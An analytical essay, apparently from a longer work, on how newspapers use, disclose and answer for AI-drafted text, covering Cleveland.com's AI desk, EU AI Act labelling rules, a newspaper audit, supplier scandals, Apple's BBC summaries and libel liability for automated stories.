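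The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026) describes how an Ohio newspaper uses a model to draft articles. A reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to the rewrite editor, who prompts the model for a full draft. The editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final check before publication. In one case, the reporter Hannah Drown sent notes on the possible repossession of 41 county sheriff's cruisers, and the desk helped turn them into a 600-word article.

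This is a better arrangement than CNET's, because the reporter has the notes, knows what people said and can spot a made-up quotation. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that the model is most likely to get quotations wrong. Atassi said that errors do come up but none had been published. One current or former staff member told the Post that the AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails, and Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every one. Neither gave figures. The workload gives some reason for doubt, since the paper expects its reporters in three outlying counties to file four stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves two hours per story for the reporting, the notes and the final check, which is plenty for a rewritten press release but very little for a dispute over land.

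At Cleveland.com, the byline on an AI-assisted story depends on how much the reporter did. CJR reports that the story carries only the reporter's name unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release or a meeting transcript. In that case, the reporter shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk". By this rule, Drown's article on the sheriff's cars would carry her name alone. The Post found a note at the bottom of the articles with the shared byline, saying that AI tools had assisted and that staff had reviewed the text.

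Quinn defended the rule by telling CJR that AI is a tool "like Microsoft Excel is a tool" and that the paper had never disclosed its use of Excel. But a reporter who adds up a budget in Excel still writes every sentence of the story, and Excel can't introduce an invented quotation. The comparison also conflicts with the paper's practice of putting a note on stories made from press releases, which would be unnecessary if AI needed no more disclosure than Excel.

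A better argument for the rule is that a reporter who gathered the facts and read the draft can vouch for the story however the sentences were produced, while one who forwarded a press release can vouch for very little. But readers don't know the rule. Someone who sees "Express Desk" on one story will naturally conclude that a person wrote the next one, which has only a reporter's name. The paper has also changed its signatures, which makes the rule harder to guess. It earlier published AI-produced articles signed "Staff Reports" with a note at the end, according to Cleveland Scene, a local weekly.

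In September 2026, Kaitlin Durbin, who covers government for Cleveland.com, discovered that the site had published a story under her name while she was on her honeymoon, reporting that Cuyahoga County's law director was stepping down. "I did not write or review a word of it," Durbin wrote on X, and asked whether the site thought it owned her name. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name*, reported that the AI-assisted desk had produced the article. The paper removed her byline and added a correction stating that it had been there "in error". The article is now signed "Cleveland.com Express Desk".

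Quinn told Futurism that it was "a simple mistake, the result of a miscommunication between a couple of editors", and that the paper learned of the error from Durbin's post and corrected it immediately. Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026), a blog post by the author of journalism textbooks, quotes the reply and criticizes it as far too casual. It argues that readers who used to trust Durbin's name will now wonder whether the person named on a story wrote it, or whether a person wrote it at all.

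Quinn's explanation is plausible, and newspapers also put the wrong name on stories when no AI is involved. But in the procedure he had described in February, the draft goes back to the reporter before publication, and the reporter named on this story never saw it. A different reporter may have checked it, or only an editor. Nobody at the paper noticed the wrong name until Durbin complained in public. If the story had contained a mistake about the law director, Durbin's sources in county government would have blamed her for it.

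### When EU law requires a label

In the European Union, whether a publisher must disclose AI-written text depends largely on whether a person reviewed it. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to label certain published texts that AI generated or altered. The European Commission explained the rule in its non-binding guidelines of July 20, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

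The duty falls on the media outlet. Journalists who use AI under its instructions are not deployers in their own right, and an outlet remains the deployer when freelancers use the system on its behalf and under its control. To find out whether a text needs a label, the outlet has to work through four questions:

1. Did an AI system generate or alter the text? The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so most template systems probably fall outside it.
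2. Did the outlet publish the text? It did if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, including paying subscribers. Internal documents don't count, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.
3. Does the text inform the public on a matter of public interest? The Commission interprets this broadly, to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and economic or cultural developments that people might debate. One of its examples is an AI summary of a newspaper's own article about a town council decision.
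4. Did the text go through human review or editorial control, and does somebody hold editorial responsibility for it? If both are true, the outlet doesn't have to label it.

Human review requires one or more people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor or similar authority can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. The Commission does not accept spell-checking, automated review or quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content as sufficient. Having an editorial policy is also not enough. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person then corrects the grammar, the article needs a label.

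The exception lapses if AI changes the substance of the text after approval. Suppose an editor approves the Halden Tools story, and the website's software later has a language model rewrite it in a simpler style for a younger audience. The new version counts as AI-generated even though the original passed review. Presumably the outlet could restore the exception by having an editor review the new version, though the Commission doesn't address that.

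Editorial responsibility requires a person or company to hold "the ultimate legal responsibility" for publication. This is stricter than the Media Freedom Act's definition, which applies regardless of liability. The outlet should also publish the identity and contact details of the person, company or office responsible, somewhere easy to find. The Commission accepts a website's terms and conditions as such a place, which is lenient because few readers with a complaint would think of looking there.

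When a label is necessary, readers must be able to see it without clicking or using special tools, by the time they first encounter the text. CNET's original disclosure, which readers had to open from the byline, would not have met this requirement. A note at the end of a long article might not meet it either.

Most of the automated text in the earlier cases appeared in the United States, but it shows where the line runs. If an outlet published the same kinds of text in the EU today, the guidelines would probably give these results:

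| Text | Label under Article 50(4)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AP's templated earnings stories | No | The software follows rules that people wrote |
| CNET's finance explainers | No | Editors reviewed them, though not very well |
| Politico's Live Summaries | Yes | By the union's account, no editor checked them |
| Politico's Report-Builder | No | Only the subscriber who asked could read the report |
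| Prism News | Yes | The site publishes without human input |

Two of these results are awkward. Report-Builder's reports described invented lobbying campaigns and nobody reviewed them, yet they need no label because each had a single reader. Article 50(1) would still require the system's developer to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. CNET's explainers need no label because the Commission asks only whether a genuine check took place, not how many errors it caught. An outlet that fact-checks every draft but misses half the errors therefore doesn't have to label its articles, even though it would have to label nearly perfect summaries published without a check.

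The Commission also lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes to qualify for the exception, so newsrooms that already edit carefully avoid extra paperwork. In practice, this leaves each outlet to decide whether its review was good enough, at least until an authority asks about it.

### How rarely newspapers disclose AI

Before the EU rule took effect, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues examined how much AI-written text American newspapers were publishing and how often they told their readers. For their paper, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), they collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had put online between June and September 2025 and ran each through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of the articles, 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture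 of human and AI writing.

The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for a disclosure of AI use. Only 7 had one. Of the 200 newspapers, 14 had a public policy on AI, and 2 of those prohibited its use.

False alarms are unlikely to explain much of the result, although detectors do make mistakes and some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, the company that makes this one. The company says Pangram wrongly flags 0.001 percent of human-written news, and an outside study found 0.08 percent. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly any columnist could have been using ChatGPT, and it flagged 5 of them, or 0.1 percent. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, but it flagged 17,059.

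A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 78.4 percent of a sample of 500 articles that Pangram had flagged as AI-generated. Even if GPTZero were right about every article on which they disagreed, the overall share would still be around 7 percent. The larger uncertainty is what the AI did. In a "mixed" article, a model could have written three paragraphs or polished a reporter's own. The detector also can't show whether an editor reviewed the text, so some of the unlabelled articles would have been legal under the EU's rule.

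Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7 percent at larger ones. Weather stories had the highest rate of any subject, at about 28 percent. At Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, 81 percent of weather articles were flagged, though the company discloses AI use in its weather reports. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, opinion articles were about six times as likely as news articles to be flagged, mostly because of guest contributors like Druckenmiller.

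The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found at least one fabricated or wrong claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Differences between the newspapers may explain part of the gap, because small papers with few editors published more of the AI text. The AI text also came from models available in mid-2025 or earlier. But 41 percent is too high for careful review to have been the norm, and it suggests that readers in 2025 had good reason to want AI-generated articles labelled.

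### What disclosure does to readers' trust

Publishers have a commercial reason to avoid labelling AI use, because readers may trust a labelled article less. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether the amount of detail in a label matters. They recruited 40 people around a research institute and had ChatGPT rewrite six real news articles, three on politics and three on lifestyle. Each article had one version with small edits and one largely written by the model.

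All participants first read four articles with no disclosure. Half then read eight with a one-line disclosure, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other half read eight with a detailed disclosure, which described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants rated its fairness, accuracy and lack of bias, and could spend a token to see its source. After each set of four, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

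| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Tokens spent on sources, per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

A one-line disclosure did not measurably lower trust. The detailed disclosure lowered trust in the lifestyle articles but not in the political ones. It was also associated with fewer subscriptions, but that difference was statistically significant only for the articles written largely by AI, where 22 percent would subscribe. When the researchers showed participants both kinds of disclosure, 22 of 34 preferred the detailed version. They liked knowing what the AI had done and having somewhere to report errors.

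The study was small, and most of the participants were between 25 and 34. Because the articles without disclosure always came first, some of the later drop in subscriptions could reflect boredom or a growing awareness of the experiment's purpose. The token results are a poor measure of distrust, since participants mostly said they looked up sources out of interest in the topic. In a companion eye-tracking paper, *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found that people looked longer and moved their eyes more when reading articles with a one-line label, but not with a detailed one. The researchers suspect that a short label makes readers wonder what the AI did and search the article for clues.

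The researchers also excluded 6 of the 40 participants, who had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, even though it was at the top of each article and they had been told to read it. Many more readers would presumably miss it on an ordinary news site, where nobody tells them to read it.

### Whether a responsible editor makes a label unnecessary

Quinn's defence and the EU's exception both rest on the idea that readers don't need a label if a responsible editor has checked the text. The argument runs as follows:

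1. Readers need to know whether they can rely on a text and whom to hold to account if it is wrong.
2. Whether they can rely on it depends on how well somebody checked it, whatever produced the first draft.
3. If an editor has checked the text and a publisher answers for it, readers have what they need.
4. A label would add only a fact about the drafting, which readers can't use and which may lead them to distrust accurate text.
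5. A publisher with a responsible editor therefore doesn't need to label the text.

Readers care about more than reliability and accountability. One participant in the disclosure experiment saw no point in subscribing to an outlet that makes most of its articles with AI, because "then I can just get the news myself." Even a careful editorial check doesn't address this concern about what a subscription pays for.

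The claim that reliability depends on checking is largely right, and it applies to human drafts as well. If review caught every error, the origin of a draft would not matter. But CNET's editors missed faults in more than half of their AI-drafted explainers, and in the newspaper audit, articles flagged as AI-generated contained false claims far more often than the others. As long as review misses this many errors, knowing how an article was drafted helps a reader decide whether to look for a second source.

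The argument's weakest assumption is that readers benefit from a check they can't see. Readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article in the EU was written by a person, drafted by AI and thoroughly checked by an editor, or drafted by AI and published unchecked without the label it should have had. The detailed disclosures in the experiment mentioned human editors at a fictitious news outlet, and participants couldn't find out whether anyone had reviewed the articles.

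Staff can review an article and still miss an error. CJR describes how the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool from its owner, McClatchy, to produce an article from its reporters' earlier work on allegations of sexual assault. The reporters reviewed the article, as company policy requires, but missed a sentence that confused the experiences of different women. A reader who knew only that staff had reviewed the article would have had no reason to doubt that sentence.

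A defender of the argument could reply that readers can't see the fact-checking of human-written articles either, and that newspapers don't label the ones they check badly. That is a fair point, but a reporter who writes an article has at least had to think about what it claims, even if no editor reads it afterwards. An unreviewed AI draft may be published without anyone having read it.

Some evidence supports the worry that labels make people distrust accurate text, but mostly for long disclosures on articles that AI largely wrote. In the experiment, a single-line disclosure reduced trust in the outlet little or not at all. A loss of trust can also be justified, as readers would have been right to become more wary of the AI-generated articles in the 2025 audit.

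The argument therefore holds for small uses such as spelling and grammar, where a label would tell readers almost nothing. It doesn't justify failing to disclose that a language model drafted an article, unless the publisher can show outsiders that somebody checked it. A publisher could do so with a short label that opens to give more detail, which participants repeatedly suggested in the experiment's interviews. The label could say that AI drafted the article, and the detail could name the editor who checked it and the sources the editor used. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep a log of how they use AI, which would supply most of this information. An editor could still falsely claim to have checked an article, but the claim would be specific and carry the editor's name, and a colleague or a regulator could later test it against the log.

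## Text from outside suppliers and platforms

A publisher can label or log AI-written text only if it knows someone used AI. Newspapers often don't know, because much of what they print comes from freelancers and syndicates, companies that sell the same comics, columns and features to many papers. AP's earnings stories also depended on outside suppliers, but AP had helped design the stories and tested them for months. A newspaper that buys a finished feature usually knows far less about how the supplier made it.

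*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, divides editorial authority into the right to decide what appears, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the result. An editor who handles a staff reporter's story shares in all three. When a newspaper buys a text, one company may decide to print it, another may vouch for the facts, and readers may blame whichever company's name is on the cover.

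### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published "Heat Index", a summer guide of more than fifty pages. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* reports that ten of the fifteen books it recommended had false titles and descriptions. For example, the guide credited the novelist Andy Weir with *The Last Algorithm*, a book he never wrote, about a programmer who discovers a conscious AI.

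Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer in Chicago, wrote the list. He told Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he had asked ChatGPT for recommendations and had not checked its answers. His article on hammocks also quoted Mark Ellison as a national park official, but Ellison ran his own company and had never spoken to him. Apparently no one else involved knew that Buscaglia had used AI, and he took all the blame. He freelanced at night after a day job, and said he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words.

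Buscaglia sold the guide to King Features, a syndicate owned by the publisher Hearst. King said that he had not disclosed his use of AI and that it would no longer work with him. It also said it had a strict policy against creating material with AI, but the policy did not lead anyone to check the books. Buscaglia said he had submitted a first draft, which King apparently accepted without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at King was responsible for editing it. King's public statement did not promise any new rule, and the company declined to answer questions about its existing policy, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*.

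The Sun-Times circulation department bought the guide to save money, and the paper's editors never saw it. A spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media for *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed the guide, and that they had not traditionally reviewed King's inserts, because "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". Melissa Bell, the chief executive, had approved the arrangement soon after she arrived in 2024. Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes her reasoning: "Let's not sacrifice any revenue."

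The Sun-Times first stressed that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the guide. In a fuller statement, reproduced by Miller (2025) in *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)*, the newspaper said it was "equally unacceptable" that it had not told readers the section came from outside. It did not charge subscribers for the edition. It also changed its rules. Licensed material must now be labeled with its source, must not look like the newsroom's own work, and must be reviewed by the newspaper's standards team and editors.

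The Inquirer had put its name on the guide's cover too, although its news staff had no part in producing it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The paper's editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a violation of "our own internal policies" and said the paper was looking for ways to vet such supplements better. The Inquirer had published the guide without editing it and applied its AI policy only afterward.

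Bell wrote that "people made choices to allow this to happen" at every step, which is true, but the choices were not equally bad. Buscaglia knew that he had not checked the list. King was selling a finished product and was in the best position to catch the error, because one check by King would have protected every newspaper that bought the guide. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Buscaglia compiled the guide in February, so King had about three months to check it.

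The newspapers' failure is easier to understand, since the guide was attractive precisely because it filled dozens of pages without extra work for their staff. Even at ten minutes a page, the 64-page Chicago version would have taken an editor almost eleven hours, and the Sun-Times had just cut its editorial staff by 20 percent, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). But nobody needed to check every page to find out that something was wrong. If an editor had looked up three of the fifteen books at random, the chance that all three were real would have been

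(5/15) × (4/14) × (3/13) ≈ 0.02

so a few minutes' work had a 98 percent chance of exposing the list. A spot check can easily miss rare errors, but it is a cheap way to discover that a supplier has done no checking at all.

### Sports Illustrated and AdVon

Sports Illustrated had a similar scandal in November 2023, and its publisher responded very differently. Futurism reported that several writers credited with the magazine's online product reviews did not exist. One reviewer's photograph was for sale on a website of AI-generated portraits, and his biography said he had "spent much of his life outdoors". According to Tobitt, two sources also told Futurism that AI had produced the articles themselves.

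The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, denied this. It said an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and assured Arena that people wrote and edited all of them. Arena said AdVon's writers had used pen names to protect their privacy, a practice Arena did not condone. It removed the articles and ended the partnership. Gannett, which had also published AdVon's reviews, said AdVon had assured it that "the content was NOT AI-generated", the Press Herald reported.

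Both denials relied on AdVon's own assurances. An AdVon training video that surfaced later shows a manager editing an article whose source is listed as "AI". The article carried the name of one of Sports Illustrated's invented reviewers, but it was for another magazine, Yoga Journal. AdVon responded that it used AI for some clients, but not for Sports Illustrated. AI therefore very likely wrote some of AdVon's articles, but the claim that it wrote Sports Illustrated's depends mainly on anonymous sources.

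Even if Arena's denial was accurate, it would not have cleared the company. The claim that the reviewer had spent his life outdoors was false no matter who wrote his reviews, and an essay from Santa Clara University rightly identifies the claim of authorship as the ethical failure. Arena could have discovered the problem by asking AdVon to arrange a phone call with one of the reviewers.

The magazine had eventually added a note to the reviews, saying that a third party had created them without its editorial staff. The Sun-Times now requires a similar statement of origin, but such a note does little on its own. The Sports Illustrated note did not name AdVon, so readers who doubted a review could not tell from it which company to ask, and the review's listed author was invented. The magazine's own journalists knew little more, and their union demanded to know "what exactly has been published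 under the SI name", according to PBS.

### Contributors who did not disclose their use of AI

A publication can edit a freelancer's work without realizing that AI wrote it. A supposed freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard deceived Wired in 2025 and also sold articles to several other publications. Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, became suspicious of a pitch from Blanchard and alerted Press Gazette. For most of Blanchard's published stories, Press Gazette could not verify that the people named in them existed.

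Tobitt reports that Business Insider took down two first-person essays by Blanchard, investigated its other contributors and removed 38 essays in all. Jamie Heller, the editor-in-chief, told staff that the additional essays raised concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity", and that the site had strengthened its verification. Such concerns are not evidence of AI use, so it would be wrong to count all 38 essays as AI-written. First-person essays are an easy target for this kind of fraud because the author is often the only source for the events described, and an editor who doesn't know who the author is has almost nothing to check.

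Requests for payment often expose false identities. Wired grew suspicious after an unusual request for payment. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, discovered that one of its columnists was not a real person when an invoice arrived in a different name. The editor then found that the columnist's social media links were dead and that another editor had already caught the same person. He acknowledged that he could have made those checks before publication and said "the mistake was mine."

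Real writers who use AI without saying so are a different problem, because they often think they have done nothing wrong. In March 2026 the Australian news site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to the country's deputy prime minister. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, had written on LinkedIn that AI wrote much of one of the articles. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT only for tasks such as proofreading, suggesting subheadings and, in some cases, finding better phrasings. Crikey's guidelines prohibit both kinds of use, so it did not need to settle which account was right.

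Crikey had announced in June 2024 that it intended to ban AI-generated news, which it called "unhuman slop" (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2024). But its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky its guidelines before she submitted the article. Tarnawsky is therefore much less culpable than Buscaglia, who had sent King a list he had not checked. Contributors can't be expected to guess that a publication forbids asking AI for a better phrase, particularly when others allow it. The Saturday Paper, whose publisher also prohibits AI in its journalism, responded less drastically to an article by Tarnawsky, keeping it online and adding a note about her limited use of ChatGPT. That seems preferable when nobody has found a factual error, because readers can still judge the text for themselves.

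The New York Times had a stronger reason to act against Alex Preston, the freelance reviewer whose AI tool had copied from The Guardian, because even people who see no harm in AI assistance would consider the copying wrong. A reader noticed that the two texts were similar, and the Times put a note above the review. Preston apologized for failing to "identify and remove overlapping language". *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* points out that this apology implies there would have been no problem if he had removed it. Many readers of criticism would disagree, since they want the reviewer's own response to the book.

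Later that year, The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age removed an opinion article by Cath Ellis, a senior academic responsible for integrity at Western Sydney University. The article urged students not to "outsource" their thinking to AI, the Australian Computer Society reported. Ellis said she had used Microsoft's Copilot to structure her own notes, but had not told the newspapers, according to *Incident 1512* in the AI Incident Database.

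### Apple's summaries of BBC news

In December 2024, Apple's software rewrote BBC News alerts and displayed a false result under the BBC's name. Apple's newer iPhones could use AI to condense several notifications into a few lines, shown beside the icon of the app that had sent them. Soon after the feature reached Britain, a summary of BBC alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this.

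The BBC complained to Apple. More errors followed, including a summary in January 2025 that said the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship before he had played the final. Apple first promised an update to make it clearer when AI had written a summary. On January 16, about five weeks after the first complaint, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It restored them later in 2025, with a warning that summarizing might change the meaning of a headline.

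The Sun-Times chose not to use its full control over its pages, whereas the BBC had no control over Apple's summaries. The BBC could not read them before they appeared, because the phones produced them, and it had made no error of its own to correct. It could have sent out another alert denying the report, but Apple's software might have summarized that one too. If editorial responsibility means effective control over what people read, Apple was responsible for these summaries, even though the reader saw the BBC's icon.

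Apple's first remedy would have helped readers blame the right company but not identify which summaries were false, and people look at notifications to avoid opening the article. Only Apple could prevent the errors, by improving the feature or switching it off for news. The BBC could influence Apple mainly by complaining in public, which a large broadcaster can do far more effectively than a local paper.

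### Which remedies would have stopped which errors

Publishers can protect themselves against text of unknown origin in five main ways:

- A contract promise commits the supplier not to use AI, or to use it only for stated tasks.
- A compensation clause, also called an indemnity, makes the supplier pay for losses that its text causes.
- An identity check establishes that a contributor exists and is who they say they are, for instance through a video call and a conversation with a previous editor.
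- A declaration of AI use accompanies each text and states which tools the writer used and for what.
- Review on arrival means that the buyer's own editors check the text before publishing it.

A compensation clause stops an error only indirectly, by giving the supplier a financial reason to check. The others would probably have had these effects:

| Case | Contract promise | Identity check | Declaration of AI use | Review on arrival |
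|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer reading list | No, King already had a rule | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Sports Illustrated | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, if it covered the authors |
| "Margaux Blanchard" | No | Yes | No | Yes, if editors had contacted the people named |
| New York Times review | Possibly | No | Probably | Only by comparison with other reviews |
| Crikey | Probably, if it had sent the rules | No | Probably | Unlikely |
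| Apple's summaries | No | No | No | Only Apple could have done it |

Declarations work best with people who have nothing to hide, because somebody who has invented a name and a career will lie on the form. Tarnawsky readily described what she had used ChatGPT for when Crikey asked, so she would presumably have answered the same question on a form. Buscaglia told reporters that he sometimes used AI for research, and a question about the reading list might have reminded him that he had not checked it.

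Identity checks catch impostors, but they would not have helped in the Crikey and New York Times cases, where every person was who they claimed to be. They also make it harder for new writers to get a first assignment, and the Mississippi editor regretted having to treat newcomers with so much suspicion. Still, a video call is a small burden compared with having an article removed, and a publication can skip it for writers it already knows.

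Reviewing outside text when it arrives covers the most cases, provided that editors check the author as well as the text. They can then find invented books, experts and witnesses, whether or not the writer admits to using AI. In 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of the Toronto magazine The Local, contacted people quoted in earlier articles by a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee, and they denied speaking to her. Four publications had already printed her work. Editors are much less likely to detect an accurate article that breaks a rule on AI, as happened at Crikey.

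### What a contract can pass on

Publishers sometimes blame a supplier for an error because it broke its promise. A contract can shift some of the cost to the supplier. With a suitable clause, the Sun-Times could have asked King to pay for the edition the paper gave away and for the hours its staff spent looking for other errors. King could then have tried to recover the money from Buscaglia.

It would probably not have recovered much from someone working at such low rates. A compensation clause can recover only what the supplier is able to pay, which is nothing if the supplier doesn't exist. The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland found that Goldiee's article contained quotations that were probably fabricated, in breach of "the author's contractual obligations". The contract gave the journal grounds for a complaint against her, but the editor still had to apologize to readers and to the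 people she had misquoted. It is also hard to calculate what a supplier would owe for the loss of readers' trust.

A supplier's contract doesn't settle what a newspaper owes its readers, who didn't sign it and usually can't see it. They bought the Sun-Times, whose name was on the cover, and the Sun-Times chose what to put inside. The paper still had a duty to tell them which books were invented, even though King's promise not to use AI may explain why the paper trusted King, and so makes the paper less blameworthy.

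News agencies are the best example of accountability moving at least partly to the supplier. When a local newspaper prints a story credited to AP, many readers will hold AP responsible for a mistake in it, and AP will correct the story under its own name. This happens because the newspaper names AP and AP answers in public, and a private contract achieves neither. The newspaper also has to print AP's correction, since AP can't send one to that paper's subscribers. King could have published a list of the ten made-up books on its own website, but hardly anyone who had read about them in the Sun-Times would have seen it.

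## When a publisher is legally liable for automated text

A newspaper's contract with a supplier doesn't bind the people the newspaper writes about. Someone whose reputation suffers because of an automated story can sue the newspaper for defamation, even if the supplier has promised to reimburse it.

Suppose a newspaper's template system turns a county court's table of results into short reports. The court records each outcome as a number, and the software translates 2 as "was convicted of" and 3 as "was cleared of". In January the court renumbers its outcomes so that 2 means cleared, but nobody updates the software. When a judge clears Martin Vale of theft, the newspaper publishes "Martin Vale, 43, of Eastbrook, was convicted of theft on Tuesday."

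To win damages in an American court, Vale would have to establish five things:

- The newspaper made a false and defamatory statement of fact, meaning one that would lower him in other people's opinion. Anyone can check a conviction against the court's records, and an accusation of theft is plainly damaging.
- The statement was about him. His name, age and town are enough to identify him.
- The newspaper published it, which requires only that one other person read it.
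- The newspaper was at fault, to the degree that the law requires for someone in his position.
- The statement harmed him, for instance by costing him a job.

Fault is the only part of a libel claim that becomes much harder to judge when software wrote the sentence. In a 2014 law journal article on automated journalism, Lin Weeks explains that courts interpret a statement as a reasonable reader would, so the writer's intentions don't affect what it means. In *How Libel Law Applies to Automated Journalism*, Peters (2021) asks whether a program can have an opinion for the purposes of the opinion defence. The same approach would deal with that question. If a match report calls a goalkeeper's performance dismal, readers will take that as a judgment whether or not anybody holds it.

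Defamation claims over most errors in template stories would fail at the first element, because American courts generally expect a defamatory statement to suggest something morally discreditable, according to Weeks. AP's false report that Netflix had missed its forecast suggested nothing of that kind, and neither does crediting a goal to the wrong player. A system that reports criminal cases therefore carries far more legal risk than one that reports earnings, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

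Vale would also have a much weaker case if the court's table had been wrong. Most American states protect a fair and accurate report of an official record, even when the record contains an error. That protection doesn't help the newspaper here, because the software misreported a correct record.

A prompt correction can reduce the damages a newspaper owes. In California, someone who never asks a newspaper for a correction can usually recover only provable financial losses.

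### Negligence and actual malice

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person like Vale must show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and states may require more. Weeks contrasted Pennsylvania, where negligence was enough, with New York, where a private person had to show that the publisher had been "grossly irresponsible" on a matter of public concern.

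How much care is reasonable depends on the danger. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The figures here are invented:

| | Cost of checking one story | Chance of a serious error | Harm if it happens | Expected harm per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | $3 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 |
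| Football result | $3 | 1 in 100 | $10 | $0.10 |

Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why a newspaper could reasonably publish football results unread and still be negligent if it published convictions unread. Vale would probably win on this point because the newspaper could have arranged for the court to warn it of changes, set the software to stop when the share of convictions suddenly jumped, or had an editor look up each conviction.

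If Vale were the mayor, he would have to prove "actual malice", a standard that the US Supreme Court set for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended to public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was false, not that the publisher acted out of spite. The test concerns what the publisher actually believed, so carelessness alone doesn't meet it. According to Weeks, a fact-checker's failure to catch an error isn't enough, and having information on file that contradicts the story doesn't automatically prove actual malice.

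Software doesn't know or doubt anything, and it can't be careless. "It's hard to talk about the knowledge that an algorithm has," the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky told Georgiev in *A robot commits libel. Who is responsible?*. Weeks imagines a blogger who lets a program combine news stories with opinion polls, checks it for a few days and then leaves it running. The program mixes up its inputs and produces the headline "Smith tells voters he's accepted campaign bribes". The blogger was clearly careless but had no thoughts about Smith.

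This gives publishers an incentive to skip editorial review. An editor who reads the story about the mayor, suspects it is wrong and publishes it anyway has probably shown actual malice. If no editor reviews the story, the publisher can truthfully say that nobody doubted it, because nobody read it before publication. The Supreme Court has partly closed this gap by accepting evidence that a publisher deliberately avoided the truth. But a newspaper that cuts back on editorial review to save money is not obviously trying to avoid the truth about the mayor.

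The newspaper's legal position changes once somebody complains. One complaint is enough to show that a template is turning acquittals into convictions, and a newspaper that kept publishing the template's reports would know that more of them would be false. A newspaper that uses a language model knows from the start that the model sometimes invents things, but doesn't know which sentences are invented. It is unclear whether this general knowledge amounts to reckless disregard for the truth of a particular sentence.

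Weeks suggests that courts might treat automated stories like stories from anonymous sources and expect the publisher to do more to verify them. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court said a publisher is unlikely to persuade a court that it acted in good faith if it made up the story or relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call. The comparison is a poor one for Vale's story, which had an official source, but it suits a story that a language model writes about a person without any source. An editor has no more reason to believe such a story than one from an anonymous caller.

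### Designers, defects and liability without fault

If the software can't be at fault, a court can examine the people who designed, tested and supervised it. Georgiev says a bot can't act with actual malice, but "its designer can". Amy Kristin Sanders, a media law scholar, told him that news organizations sometimes adopt technology they admit they don't understand, and that this is "not a defense".

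Dividing the work among several people makes fault harder to prove. Suppose the newspaper's programmer read the court's notice about the new numbers and ignored it, while the editor in charge of court news never heard about it. This hardly matters for negligence, because a careful newspaper would have made sure that the notice led to a change in the software. Actual malice is harder to prove, since *Sullivan* requires the knowledge to belong to someone responsible for the publication. If a court considered only the editor's knowledge, the newspaper would escape liability.

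 That would be too narrow for a template system, in which the programmer's rule decides whether readers see "convicted" or "cleared".

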